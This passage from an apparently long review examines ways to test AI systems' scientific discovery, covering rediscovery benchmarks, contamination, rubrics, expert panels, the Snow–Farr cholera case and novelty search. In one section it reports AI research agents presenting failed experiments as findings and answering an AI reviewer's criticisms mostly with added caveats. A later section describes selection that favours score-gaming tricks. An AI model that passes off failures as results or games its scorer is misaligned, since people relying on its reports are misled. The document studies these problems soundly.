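The model's training data also ran until December 2023, six months past the cutoff, so it may have included some of the papers the model was supposed to anticipate. Those six months would be a safety margin, as Jiang describes them, only if training had ended before the cutoff. One idea that did well matched IP-Adapter, an August 2023 method for controlling image generators. The same model wrote both groups of ideas, so the leak doesn't obviously explain the difference between them, but it does make it hard to treat the 81% as evidence of foresight.

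*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tests whether a system can ask good questions. In a pilot on planets outside the solar system, a system read 2,512 papers from before 2021 and wrote ten questions, which Mao froze. A program retrieved the eight most similar papers from 2021 to 2026 for each question. A judge decided whether those papers answered the question, made progress on it, posed it without answering it, or ignored it. The judge also recorded what happened to the question's premise, because research sometimes answers a question by showing that it rested on a mistake.

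That happened once in the pilot. An influential analysis had found surprisingly little water in the atmosphere of the planet HD 209458 b, and the system asked whether the shortage was real or came from the assumptions behind the analysis. By 2025, three independent analyses had found an ordinary amount of water. Of the other nine questions, later papers answered one, made progress on seven and posed one without answering it.

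Astronomers publish so much that almost any sensible question gets some attention, so a score of ten out of ten is not very impressive. In a larger run, Mao made questions by inserting the main results of randomly chosen papers into a template, and later work engaged with 73% of them. When a language model was asked directly for valuable questions, later work engaged with 96% of them but answered only 15%, compared with 11% of the template questions. Later papers answered 39% of the questions from methods that first looked for tensions between earlier papers.

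To test the judging, Mao also had two people label 90 cases independently. Their agreement was 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while leading language models agreed with one another at 0.60. Checking the models only against each other would have made the labels seem fairly reliable. Mao reports that the comparisons between methods held up under three different judges, but the absolute percentages depend on who does the labelling.

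### Leaks through search and through training

In mathematics, no one has to judge whether an answer matches the withheld discovery, because Lean can check a proof whether or not it resembles the published one. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collects 110 problems that were open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved, along with 90 that remain open. Seven AI agents attempted 50 of the problems, 40 of which had been solved. Without access to any documents, the agents each solved between zero and seven of the 40. With access to the live web, the best agent solved 27, and nearly all of the successes came after the agent had downloaded the published solution.

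*Contamination* is the presence of the answer, or strong hints of it, in a model's training data or in what it can search. An examiner can greatly limit what the system finds by searching if she disconnects it from the web and inspects every file it receives, though this takes patience. Yao and colleagues found that at least 35 of the problem files they started from recorded the answer, and they rewrote comments in 47 of their own files because the wording hinted at it.

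She can't inspect a model's memory in the same way. At every cutoff Mao tested, the questions that a language model wrote unaided were the closest in wording to the later literature, but later papers answered them about as often as the random ones. The model seems to have retained which topics astronomers would discuss, but not what they found.

The simplest remedy is to use discoveries made after the model's training ended. Chen and colleagues looked separately at the 236 papers that first became public after 22 March 2026, the latest training cutoff among their models. The tournament still matched 31.1% of the time on these, 8.5 percentage points less than on the older papers. Because the two sets contain different papers, the drop doesn't measure how much the models had memorised, but the remaining matches are hard to attribute to memory of the papers themselves. The date is partly a guess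 because Chen and colleagues estimated one model's unpublished cutoff from its release date.

Dates alone are not enough in mathematics, because AI systems now produce many of the solutions. For 55 of the 110 solved problems, the published materials credit an AI with the key idea. A later model from the same company may descend from the system that found the proof, and it would be odd to call it rediscovery if that model found the proof again. Yao and colleagues therefore exclude such problems separately for each model they test.

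A recent discovery also doesn't stay recent. The next generation of models will have read about it, so the examiner has to keep finding new ones. If she wants to know what researchers made of an idea over several years, she has to keep an old model and wait. (Open problems avoid this difficulty because they have no answers to leak, but then she needs some other way to check the result.)

Mao also tried a generator that contains no language model and works only from the structure of the earlier evidence. It contains no information from later papers, yet it produced more questions that later work answered than the language model did. This makes it a clean control for leakage from later papers, but it doesn't help an examiner who wants to test a language model.

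### Making a model forget

Another approach is to remove a known discovery from a trained model. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes choosing a result and collecting everything that leads to it, including its proofs, paraphrases and supporting lemmas. Yang calls this collection the result's *forget-closure*. The examiner removes all of it from the model, verifies the removal, and then gives the model basic axioms and tools and asks it to derive the result again.

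One of Yang's examples is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way of finding a word in a long text. The examiner would remove the algorithm and all explanations of it, ask the model for an efficient search method, and run whatever the model wrote on hidden test cases.

Yang presents no experiment, and existing methods for removing knowledge are unreliable. A model may stop stating a fact but still use it, and a little further training can bring the fact back. Even if these methods improve, the examiner will still have to decide how much to remove, and the result of the test will depend on her choice. In mathematics every theorem follows from the axioms, so removing everything that leads to the result would leave the model nothing to work with. If she leaves in a lemma that is one step from the theorem, the task is easy, but if she takes out most of number theory, a failure shows only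 that the model can't rebuild number theory.

### General relativity from the books of 1911

Never teaching the model the answer would be cleaner. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. He would accept success as a sign of AGI. In an earlier version, quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he asked whether a system could come up with relativity from the information Einstein had.

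Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, uses the same case to argue that current language models would fail. Zahavy, who also works at Google DeepMind, thinks they are good at finding patterns in data and increasingly good at deduction, but have no mechanism for inventing an explanation when data are scarce. This argument doesn't require training a 1911 model.

Several groups have trained models on old text, though mostly for other reasons. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares a number of these models. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, which cost about $1,440 in computing and writes convincing period prose that doesn't always make sense.

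| Model | Parameters | Training text ends |
|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 |
| GPT-1914 | 0.8 billion | 1914 |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 |

None of these is well suited to Hassabis's test. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained the largest, talkie, on text from before 1931, and by then newspapers had been writing about Einstein for more than a decade. TypewriterLM's training text stops at 1913, when Einstein and Marcel Grossmann published an outline of general relativity that already contained much of its mathematics. GPT-1900's training text predates all of this, but the model would have to discover special relativity before general relativity.

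The supply of old text is a further limit. According to Willison (2026), talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly sixty times as many. Much of what Einstein needed wasn't in English. Bernhard Riemann's work on curved spaces was in German, and the best-known account of the calculus Einstein used to describe them was in French. If a small model trained on old books in English failed to find general relativity, that would be weak evidence about larger models.

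Even with a suitable model, somebody has to write the prompt. The computer scientist Pavel Panchekha doubts that scientists of the time could have written one that led to a discovery as deep as special relativity. An examiner today could easily write such a prompt, but one such as "find a theory in which gravity is the curvature of space and time" would give the discovery away. She could ask instead for an explanation of Mercury's orbit, which people were already seeking in 1911. The model would still start with part of the work done, because Einstein had published in 1907 the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable.

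### Worlds with invented laws

An examiner can also make up the discovery. DiscoveryWorld puts a system in a simulated world where it explores, forms hypotheses and runs experiments. NewtonBench changes known physical laws and has the system work out the altered versions from simulated measurements. For instance, a designer could make gravitational force inversely proportional to distance to the power 2.5. Doubling the distance would then divide the force by about 5.7 instead of 4, and a model that used Newton's law would get the wrong answer.

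No textbook contains the altered law, so the system can't answer from memory. The examiner controls the world, so she can run new experiments in it and check whether a proposed law predicts the results. The law doesn't have to be written in the form she had in mind.

But a designer had to think of the law and program it, so the system is looking for something that already fits the designer's concepts. Changing an exponent also keeps most of Newton's framework, including the ideas of force, mass and distance. A system that does well has shown it can choose experiments and fit a law to the results, which BACON's makers would recognise as part of discovery. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) also points out that simulated worlds leave out real data and the standards of evidence that scientists apply to them.

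### Good answers that score zero

Even when the answer is kept secret, these tests give a system no credit for a good proposal that differs from the one on the list.

Suppose a body of literature supports 20 equally good directions for research, and the answer key contains only the one that a particular group happened to pursue. A system that proposes one of the 20 at random matches the key 5% of the time. If it proposes five different ones, it has a 25% chance of a match, so it fails 75% of the time even though all its proposals are good.

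Suppose each reading list in Reconstruction supported nine equally good ideas, and a perfect system proposed five of them. It would recover the real paper 5/9 of the time, or 56%, and 11% of its hypotheses would match. The best single models recovered 55% of the papers, with a match rate of nearly 15% under the same judges. Many of their hypotheses are probably bad, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether a model had five good ideas or four bad ones and a lucky one.

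Testing on hundreds of papers averages out luck, but the scoring still favours ideas that researchers in the field were likely to pursue next. It also rewards repetition, because a system that submits the most predictable idea five times in different words can get five matches, while one that offers five different ideas can expect at most one.

A longer key makes it more likely that a good proposal will match. If the key contains 5 of the 20 good directions, the chance that at least one of five good proposals matches rises from 25% to 81%. Comparing ideas with a whole later literature, as Jiang and Mao do, has this advantage, but a vague idea is also more likely to resemble something in a big collection. A direction that nobody took up still scores zero. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866 and biologists ignored them until 1900, so Jiang's test, with its window of two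 and a half years, would have scored them zero.

Jiang found that the ideas a model judge rated as more novel tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.29 among the ideas written with retrieval. He concludes that model judges overrate ideas that merely sound novel, and some of his examples are grand but empty. But an idea that was ahead of its field would also get a high rating for novelty and have no matching paper. Jiang accepts that his method may undervalue such ideas and considers this a reasonable trade-off for measuring how well a system anticipates real trends. It is a serious drawback for someone who wants to know whether a system can go beyond those trends.

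### Scoring the evidence for a claim

*TruthInsightBench* scores agents without an answer key. For each of 40 published studies from ten fields, it gives an agent the data and a neutral statement of the goal, but not the study's conclusions or methods. The agent decides what the data support and writes a report. To make sure there was something to find, the builders first confirmed that they could derive at least two of each study's main results from the data.

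A model judge scores the agent's claims with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. The rubric has 29 items, grouped under six headings:

- whether someone else can trace and verify the evidence
- whether the result survives reasonable changes to the analysis
- whether the agent tested rival explanations with controls
- whether the result holds in a second dataset
- whether the claim adds to earlier work
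- whether future observations could prove it wrong

For each item, the judge has to find support in the code the agent ran and the files it produced. An agent can do well by reporting a finding that the original study never mentioned, or by showing that an apparent effect isn't real.

Four coding agents built on the same language model scored between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100, with no reliable difference between them. They ran analyses competently and earned most of the points for traceable evidence and for novelty, but they did little to find out whether their conclusions were wrong. They earned about 2 of the 15 points for controls, 1 or 2 of the 15 for conclusions that survived changes to the analysis, and almost none for checking a second dataset.

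This handles the problem of the 20 directions well, since any of them could earn full marks. But the rubric measures how well an agent supports a claim, and a well-supported claim can still be false or not worth making. A dull result with excellent records can earn most of the 45 points for traceability, while novelty is worth only 10. The novelty points also depend on a model's judgement of what is new, and the tests of automated novelty checks give reason to be wary of that judgement.

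*TruthInsightBench* concludes that genuine scientific discovery remains out of reach for these agents. All four agents use the same language model, so the experiment can't show how far that conclusion extends to other models. Another useful test would be to give the judge reports by good scientists and see whether those score much higher than 60.

Historical cases allow a stronger test of evidence, because the examiner has observations that the system lacks. If a model trained on text up to 1911 produced a rival to general relativity, the examiner could calculate how much the rival theory predicts starlight will bend as it passes the edge of the Sun. Observers in 1919 found a deflection close to the 1.75 arcseconds that Einstein's finished theory predicts, about twice what he had calculated in 1911. A rival theory that gave the right figure without having been adjusted to do so would deserve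 credit, even if it looked very different from Einstein's.

### From known answers to unknown ones

If the examiner has kept the answer from the system, a rediscovery is real evidence of ability, because the system has gone from earlier material to a result that people thought worth publishing and couldn't have copied it. That is a good reason to try the system on open questions.

Success at rediscovering a withheld result doesn't imply success on open questions, partly because of how examiners choose their questions. They use discoveries that somebody has already made, so every question has an answer that people could reach with the knowledge of the time. An open question may have no such answer. The 40 solved problems in the OpenFrontiers test were all solved in 2026, and there is no reason to expect the problems that remained open to be as easy.

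The examiner can also tell which proposal is right by comparing each one with the published paper. The best single models have a match rate of just under 15%, so five hypotheses contain fewer than one match on average. A scientist working on an open question would have no paper to check the same five hypotheses against, and might spend months testing a wrong one.

King and his colleagues built a robot, Adam, to study yeast genetics. It formed hypotheses, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and revised its estimates of which were right. King describes it as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge this way. Nobody had an answer key to check its conclusions against, so the support for them had to come from the experiments.

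Mao's test also has no existing answers. On 17 August 2026 he froze 200 questions from four generators, to be scored against papers published between 2027 and 2030, which neither he nor any model can have read. If later work answers one of the questions, the system will have generated it first, but a good question that nobody takes up by the end of 2030 will count as a miss.

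## Judging new ideas and explanations without an answer key

Mao won't know until 2030 how his 200 frozen questions turned out. Someone who needs a verdict sooner can ask people to read the proposals and judge which are good. Referees do this with papers and grant applications, rarely with a list of acceptable answers. The usefulness of such verdicts depends partly on how the setter runs the judging.

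### Running a panel

Psychologists who study creativity have an established method, which Teresa Amabile called the *consensual assessment technique*. A product counts as creative to the extent that suitable judges independently agree that it is. Amabile described the method in *Social Psychology of Creativity* (1982), where she had children make collages from the same set of paper shapes and asked artists to rate how creative each collage was.

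A setter can adapt the method to research ideas in five steps:

1. Choose judges who know the field. James Kaufman and colleagues found in 2008 that students' ratings of poems agreed poorly with those of experienced poets.
2. Hide who or what produced each item, and show the items to each judge in a different random order.
3. Fix the criteria. Amabile's judges rate technical skill separately from creativity, so that she can see whether they confuse the two. She doesn't define creativity for them.
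4. Collect every judge's scores before the judges talk to each other.
5. Measure how far the scores agree.

Hiding who proposed an idea is meant to stop a famous name from influencing the score. *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (2024) cites a comparison of 28 economics journals. The journals that showed referees the authors' names were more likely to accept papers that turned out to have little impact. The journals chose their own policies, so other differences between them may explain the result.

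Agreement can look better than it is. If the ratings of any two judges correlate at r, the average of k judges has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where 1 would mean that another panel of the same size ranked everything identically. With r = 0.25, ten judges reach 0.77 but two judges reach only 0.40. A large panel can therefore produce stable averages even though its members mostly disagree.

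Judges can also agree and be wrong. This is unlikely with collages under Amabile's definition, but a research idea that every expert likes may still fail when somebody tries it.

### How far expert panels disagree

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has twice measured how consistent its reviewing is. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the 2014 experiment, in which the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about 170 of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of those papers.

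*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2021 experiment that repeated an earlier one on a larger scale. Two committees, unaware of the experiment, each judged the same 882 papers and disagreed on whether to accept 203 of them, or 23%. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35% of the papers.

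When one committee accepted a paper, the other accepted it 49% of the time, compared with 15% when the first committee rejected it. Acceptance is therefore evidence of quality, but it wouldn't be safe to rely on it for a single paper.

The committees did worst at picking the best work. One chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Someone trying to find the one outstanding idea among many will probably have similar trouble.

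More reviewers would help. Before discussion, the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.575. If reviewers' errors are independent, the formula above implies that a committee would need nearly seven times as many members to reach 0.9. Almost every paper had at least three reviews, so it would need 20 or more reviewers. Adding reviewers would still not remove a prejudice that they all share.

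Some of the disagreement may not be error. Co-authors who ranked papers they had written together disagreed about which was better around a third of the time.

### Ideas before and after somebody tries them

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) used a panel to compare researchers' ideas with a language model's. Each of 49 natural language processing researchers wrote a proposal for a new way of prompting language models. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. It generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, only about 200 of which were distinct, and ranked those.

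A language model rewrote every proposal in the same style to hide whether it came from a machine or a researcher. In a small trial, experts then did no better than guessing at telling the two apart. The 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews and scored the proposals from 1 to 10, with written definitions of the scores.

The machine's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' averaged 4.84, a difference of just under half a standard deviation. The overall scores, 4.85 and 4.68, did not differ significantly. The researchers may not have offered their best work, because 37 of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot.

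The reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to identify the best and worst quarters of the ideas, then checked whether the other half sorted those ideas the same way. They did 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The figure for NeurIPS 2021 reviewers was 66%. Overall scores correlated strongly with scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely with feasibility (0.10).

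A year later, the same team had researchers carry out the ideas (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*). It randomly assigned 43 researchers to ideas within their preferred topics, 19 to human ideas and 24 to machine-generated ones. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers scored the results without knowing where the ideas had come from.

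| Score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The scores of the machine's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures, by between 1.0 and 1.8 points. The human ideas ended with higher scores, but with so few projects, that lead could be due to chance. The lead is significant on most measures only if each of the 181 reviews is treated as independent, and reviews of the same project are not independent.

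Some of the fall may reflect luck in the first study's scores. In that study, the machine's ideas averaged about 5.5 for expected effectiveness, but the 24 that people later carried out averaged 6.0. The 19 human ideas that were carried out had scored below the average for human ideas. If both differences were pure luck, correcting for them would leave a fall of about 1.4 points for the machine's ideas and 0.3 for the human ones. The gap between the falls would then be about 1.1 points instead of 1.8, which is still large.

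People reading a proposal have to guess whether it will work, and many of the first reviewers assumed that it would. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Once there were results, reviewers could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run, or had never been compared with a strong alternative.

Carrying out a plan also shows how much time and money it requires. One of the machine's proposals called for native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers, and a reviewer had praised that part. The researcher who carried out the proposal used a model judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer complained that nobody had checked the answers by hand. Researchers dropped a planned human evaluation in this way from six of the machine's ideas and none of the human ideas. Leaving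 those six out didn't change the main result.

The novelty scores fell too, which is odd because the methods stayed the same. If newer papers had made the ideas look less original, the human ideas should have scored lower as well. Perhaps reviewers who are disappointed by the results rate everything lower. Amabile asks for separate ratings to detect this kind of spillover.

The study covers only prompting methods, and the model is now old. But it shows how much work a better judgement can take. The 43 projects together took about 4,400 hours of skilled work, while reading and reviewing a proposal had taken about half an hour.

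### Model judges and narrow questions

Model judges are much cheaper, but those in the 2024 study did poorly. The best one agreed with the reviewers 53% of the time when separating the top ideas from the bottom ones. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model-written reviews also focus on technical validity and discuss novelty less than experts' reviews do.

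*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) tested newer judges on research questions, because judging a question doesn't require deciding whether a method will work. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions from 746 recent computer science papers. Language models reconstructed each question by identifying the earlier papers that influenced the new one, the gaps those papers left, and how the new paper addressed them.

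For each case, six models read the influential earlier papers and proposed five questions each. For 50 cases, the researchers then asked two experts and two model judges whether the published paper's question or the best of GPT-5.5's five was less obvious. The experts didn't know which question came from GPT-5.5.

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the paper's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
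| Expert 1 | 7 | 39 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 19 | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 | 9 | 15 |

The scoring may overstate the model judges' preference for the generated questions. In the side-by-side format, a judge scores the paper's question alongside GPT-5.5's five, and GPT-5.5 wins if any of its questions scores higher. A judge who ranked six equally good questions at random would put one of GPT-5.5's on top 83% of the time (five in six). With Gemini as judge, GPT-5.5 won 41 of 50 comparisons, or 82%. Even if Gemini had no real preference, its scores did not reflect a difference that both experts saw.

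The experts complained that many of the generated questions were narrow. For example, if an earlier paper introduces a training method, a narrow question would be which settings make that method fail, while a broader one would be why that kind of training becomes unstable. Measuring similarity of wording didn't detect this, because the papers' own questions were closer in wording to the earlier work than the generated ones were.

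When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the model judges how closely each question was tied to its sources, the judges rated the paper's question as broader in 41 and 45 of the 50 cases. So the judges could detect narrowness, but they hadn't counted it against a question when scoring how obvious the question was.

The researchers conclude that narrowness largely explains the experts' preferences, because the judges' choices on breadth matched the first expert's choices on obviousness in 72% and 76% of cases. But the judges and the first expert all favoured the paper's question most of the time, so they would have matched in about 65% and 71% of cases by chance. The judges matched the second expert slightly less often than expected by chance. In a further trial, both experts still preferred the papers' questions in more than half of the cases when a new prompt led Gemini to write broader ones,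 so narrowness is probably only part of what they disliked.

### Graders who have their own answer

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Researchers who had written those papers, and so knew the questions unusually well, graded the results like conference submissions. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is getting data unlike the data it was built for.

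Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for the model, and additional computing for experiments. The agents did nearly all of the engineering without help, but the graders gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The papers scored higher for originality (3 and 2 out of 4) than for quality (2 and 1). The agents tried promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave them up too quickly, and presented the failures as findings. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

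The agents also had an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance, and it pointed out many of the faults the experts later found. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a generator–verifier gap may exist for research. They also note that both papers were bad, so the evidence doesn't show whether the AI reviewer would have accepted a good one.

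The graders were co-authors of the study and knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers, so they may have used those as an answer key and marked down a different approach for being different. Their main criticisms don't seem to depend on such a key, though. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on tables, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. A grader without an answer of their own could have made the same objection.

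### Writing a rubric without an answer in it

A setter can reduce this risk by writing a rubric before she reads any submissions and recording any later changes. If she writes it afterwards, she may reward whatever she liked. She should also say what each score means. On RQ-Bench's scale for obviousness, for instance, a question gets 0 if any reader would propose it as the next experiment and 3 if the earlier papers contain no hint of its angle.

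For each rubric item, she can ask whether a good answer she hasn't thought of could earn the points. Rubrics drawn from a single published paper tend to fail this test.

Cholera killed about 14,000 people in London in 1848 and 1849. William Farr, the government's leading statistician, found that the death rate fell steadily with height above the Thames, from about 102 per 10,000 people in the lowest districts to 8 in the highest. He thought harmful vapours from the river were thickest near the water, and in 1852 he published a formula relating deaths to height.

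Suppose somebody that year wanted new explanations of why the districts differed, and took her rubric from Farr's report:

- The answer names height above the Thames as the main influence (4 points).
- It explains the effect of height by vapours from the river (3 points).
- It gives a formula relating height to deaths (3 points).

She could instead have written a rubric without any particular answer in mind:

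- The answer accounts for the known differences between districts (3 points).
- It predicts something that nobody has checked and that rival explanations don't predict (3 points).
- It explains facts about cholera that it wasn't designed to explain (2 points).
- None of its parts could be swapped for something else without spoiling the explanation (2 points).

The London doctor John Snow had argued in 1849 that people catch cholera by swallowing something from the bodies of other patients, often in drinking water. He was right, but he would score zero on the rubric from Farr's report. That rubric is a reference answer set with only one answer, split into three parts. The right theory would have scored well on a rubric taken from Snow's work, but only because the rubric's author already had that theory.

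In RQ-Bench, Sinhahajari and colleagues scored the same generated questions on whether they addressed a gap in the earlier work and on how much they overlapped with the question in the published paper. GPT-5.5's best questions averaged 2.98 out of 3 on the first measure but only 1.33 out of 4 on the second. The researchers treat low overlap as a sign that the model asked something different, not as a failure.

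### Snow, Farr and four tests of an explanation

A setter can apply the four tests in the second rubric to explanations in almost any field. The tests are whether the explanation fits the known evidence, whether it makes risky predictions, how far it applies beyond the problem that prompted it (its *reach*), and whether it is hard to vary, as Deutsch requires.

Farr's theory did better on fit than Snow's, which had no formula. In Farr's formula, the death rate is inversely proportional to height plus a constant. With a constant of 13 feet and a starting point of 102 deaths per 10,000 at 10 feet, the formula gives 37 at 50 feet and 23 at 90 feet, where the recorded figures were 34 and 22. But Farr had chosen the formula to match those figures, so the match was weak evidence for his vapour theory.

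Popper thought that a theory deserves credit for a prediction only if the prediction could easily have failed. Such a prediction became testable in 1852, when the Lambeth water company began taking its water from higher up the Thames, away from London's sewage. Its competitor, Southwark and Vauxhall, kept drawing from the dirty stretch at Battersea. The two companies' pipes ran along many of the same streets. If Snow was right, neighbours at the same elevation would die at different rates depending on who sold them water, and Farr's theory gave no reason to expect that.

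When cholera returned in 1854, Snow counted 1,263 deaths in the first seven weeks in the 40,046 houses supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall, or 315 per 10,000 houses. In the 26,107 houses supplied by Lambeth, he counted 98, or about 38 per 10,000. Farr's formula can't explain a more than eightfold difference between houses in the same streets.

Snow's theory also explained more. It explained why cholera attacks the gut first, why it travels with people, and why those who handled patients' bedding and then ate without washing often fell ill. Believers in harmful vapours could apply their idea to almost any disease, but only by assuming vapours to suit each one.

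For the same reason, the vapour theory was easy to vary. If the hills had suffered most, someone could have said that the vapours rose and collected there. Snow's theory was harder to vary, because replacing the water with another cause would leave the difference between the water companies unexplained. He still had some room to adjust it, since he allowed that dirty hands and bedding could also spread the disease, and he could use them to explain cases in houses with clean water.

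All this looks easier in hindsight. In 1852 a judge could have given Snow credit for a risky prediction, but she couldn't have known that it would succeed. Using the rubric, she would have concluded that his theory was worth testing. Farr changed his mind in 1866, when cholera came back and he traced an outbreak in east London to a single water company.

### Which of these tests a machine could apply

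A program can check fit as soon as a theory produces numbers. In 1852, that test alone would have favoured Farr.

If two theories are written as programs, another program can search for the situations where they disagree most, which is where a risky prediction would be most informative. A dated record can show that the prediction came before the result. But somebody still has to collect the result, as Snow did when he went from house to house asking who supplied the water.

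A program can also test reach by applying a theory, unchanged, to data from other problems, but people have to choose those problems and decide what the theory's terms mean in each one. The evidence scoring in TruthInsightBench instead rewards an agent for showing that it ran such checks.

Deutsch's requirement is the hardest to automate. Elton considers both internal changes that leave a theory's predictions the same and how much a model would have to change to fit new data. A good explanation should need little change to fit new data. In principle, the size of that change is the length of the shortest program that turns the old model into the new one. No program can calculate this length in general, so any practical test would have to approximate it.

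Someone also has to decide which variations count. As Elton notes, any explanation can turn into any other with enough additions and deletions. Farr's formula shows why the choice matters. It had only two adjustable numbers and came close to the death rates at seven heights, so a program that counted adjustable numbers would rate it hard to vary. But the easily varied part was the story about vapours, which isn't in the formula.

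A language model could vary the story itself, reversing the direction in which the vapours move or swapping water for milk, and report which versions still explain the known facts. Deutsch might reply that a judge needs to understand explanations to do this well. The setter could try such a judge on old disputes like this one, but its training data will include how they ended. The RQ-Bench results suggest asking the judge a specific question, such as whether an account would still work if the deaths had been highest on the hills, instead of whether the explanation is good. The judges in RQ-Bench identified narrowness only when asked about it directly, though they were judging research questions, not explanations.

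## Rewarding novelty in search and training

The person who sets a task can use a test once, to judge a finished answer, or thousands of times, to decide which answers a system will produce next. Flaws in the test matter far more when it is used repeatedly. A referee who overrates vague proposals does little harm if few people write them. But if a program keeps the proposals she rates highest and generates more like them, most of its proposals will soon be vague.

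Researchers who evolve programs often find that they asked for something very different from what they meant. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al.) compares this to stories about a genie who grants a wish exactly as it was worded.

### What the highest score is worth

Suppose the quality of 1,000 ideas follows a bell curve, and a judge's random errors vary by the same amount. The scores then vary about 1.41 (√2) times as much as quality. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning idea scores on average about 1.41 × 3.24 = 4.6 standard deviations of quality above the mean.

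Quality and error contribute equally to the scores, so on average half of the winner's lead is luck. Its true quality is only about 2.3 above the mean.

| Ideas judged | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Quality of the best idea available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Judging more ideas finds better ones, but the winner's score also becomes more misleading.

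The table's figures are optimistic because they are based on the assumption that errors are random across ideas. Suppose one idea in a thousand contains a trick that gets it the top score, however good or bad the idea is. Someone who judges a single idea will almost never see such a trick, but a program that picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 ideas will pick one with a trick 63% of the time. If the program then learns from the ideas it picks, tricks will become more common.

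### Novelty search

Rewarding novelty can work surprisingly well when a program can measure it as a distance. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) described *novelty search*, an evolutionary method that rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones and ignores how close they come to the goal.

In their main experiment, a small neural network steers a simulated robot through a maze. An algorithm evolves the networks, and the usual score is how close the robot is to the goal when its time runs out. But the maze has dead ends that lead towards the goal, so a robot stuck in one scores well. A robot on the right route has to move away from the goal first, and scores badly if it gets no further than that.

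Novelty search calculates the score differently:

1. It records the robot's behaviour, which in this experiment is just the point where the robot finishes.
2. It defines the distance between two behaviours as the square of the straight-line distance between their finishing points.
3. It finds the robot's k nearest neighbours among the current population and an *archive* of earlier behaviours that were highly novel when they appeared.
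4. It scores the robot by its *sparseness*, the mean distance to those neighbours.
5. If the sparseness is above a threshold, it adds the behaviour to the archive.

For a behaviour x with nearest neighbours μ₁ to μₖ, the sparseness is

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

With k = 3, a robot that finishes 1, 2 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours scores (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3, and one that finishes 5, 6 and 8 units away scores about 42.

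To determine when to stop, the program also checks whether each robot has reached the goal. It does not use distance to the goal to choose which robots reproduce.

Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on two mazes, and included a control that gave robots random scores.

| What the score rewards | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
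| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

Even on the medium maze, novelty search needed only about a third as many trials as the search for closeness.

Under novelty search, once many robots have finished in a dead end, another that finishes there scores almost nothing. To score well, a robot has to reach somewhere new, which means learning to steer around walls. The robots that do this are *stepping stones* to a solution, and a search that scores robots by closeness to the goal discards many of them. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious a goal is, the less it helps to score by closeness to that goal.

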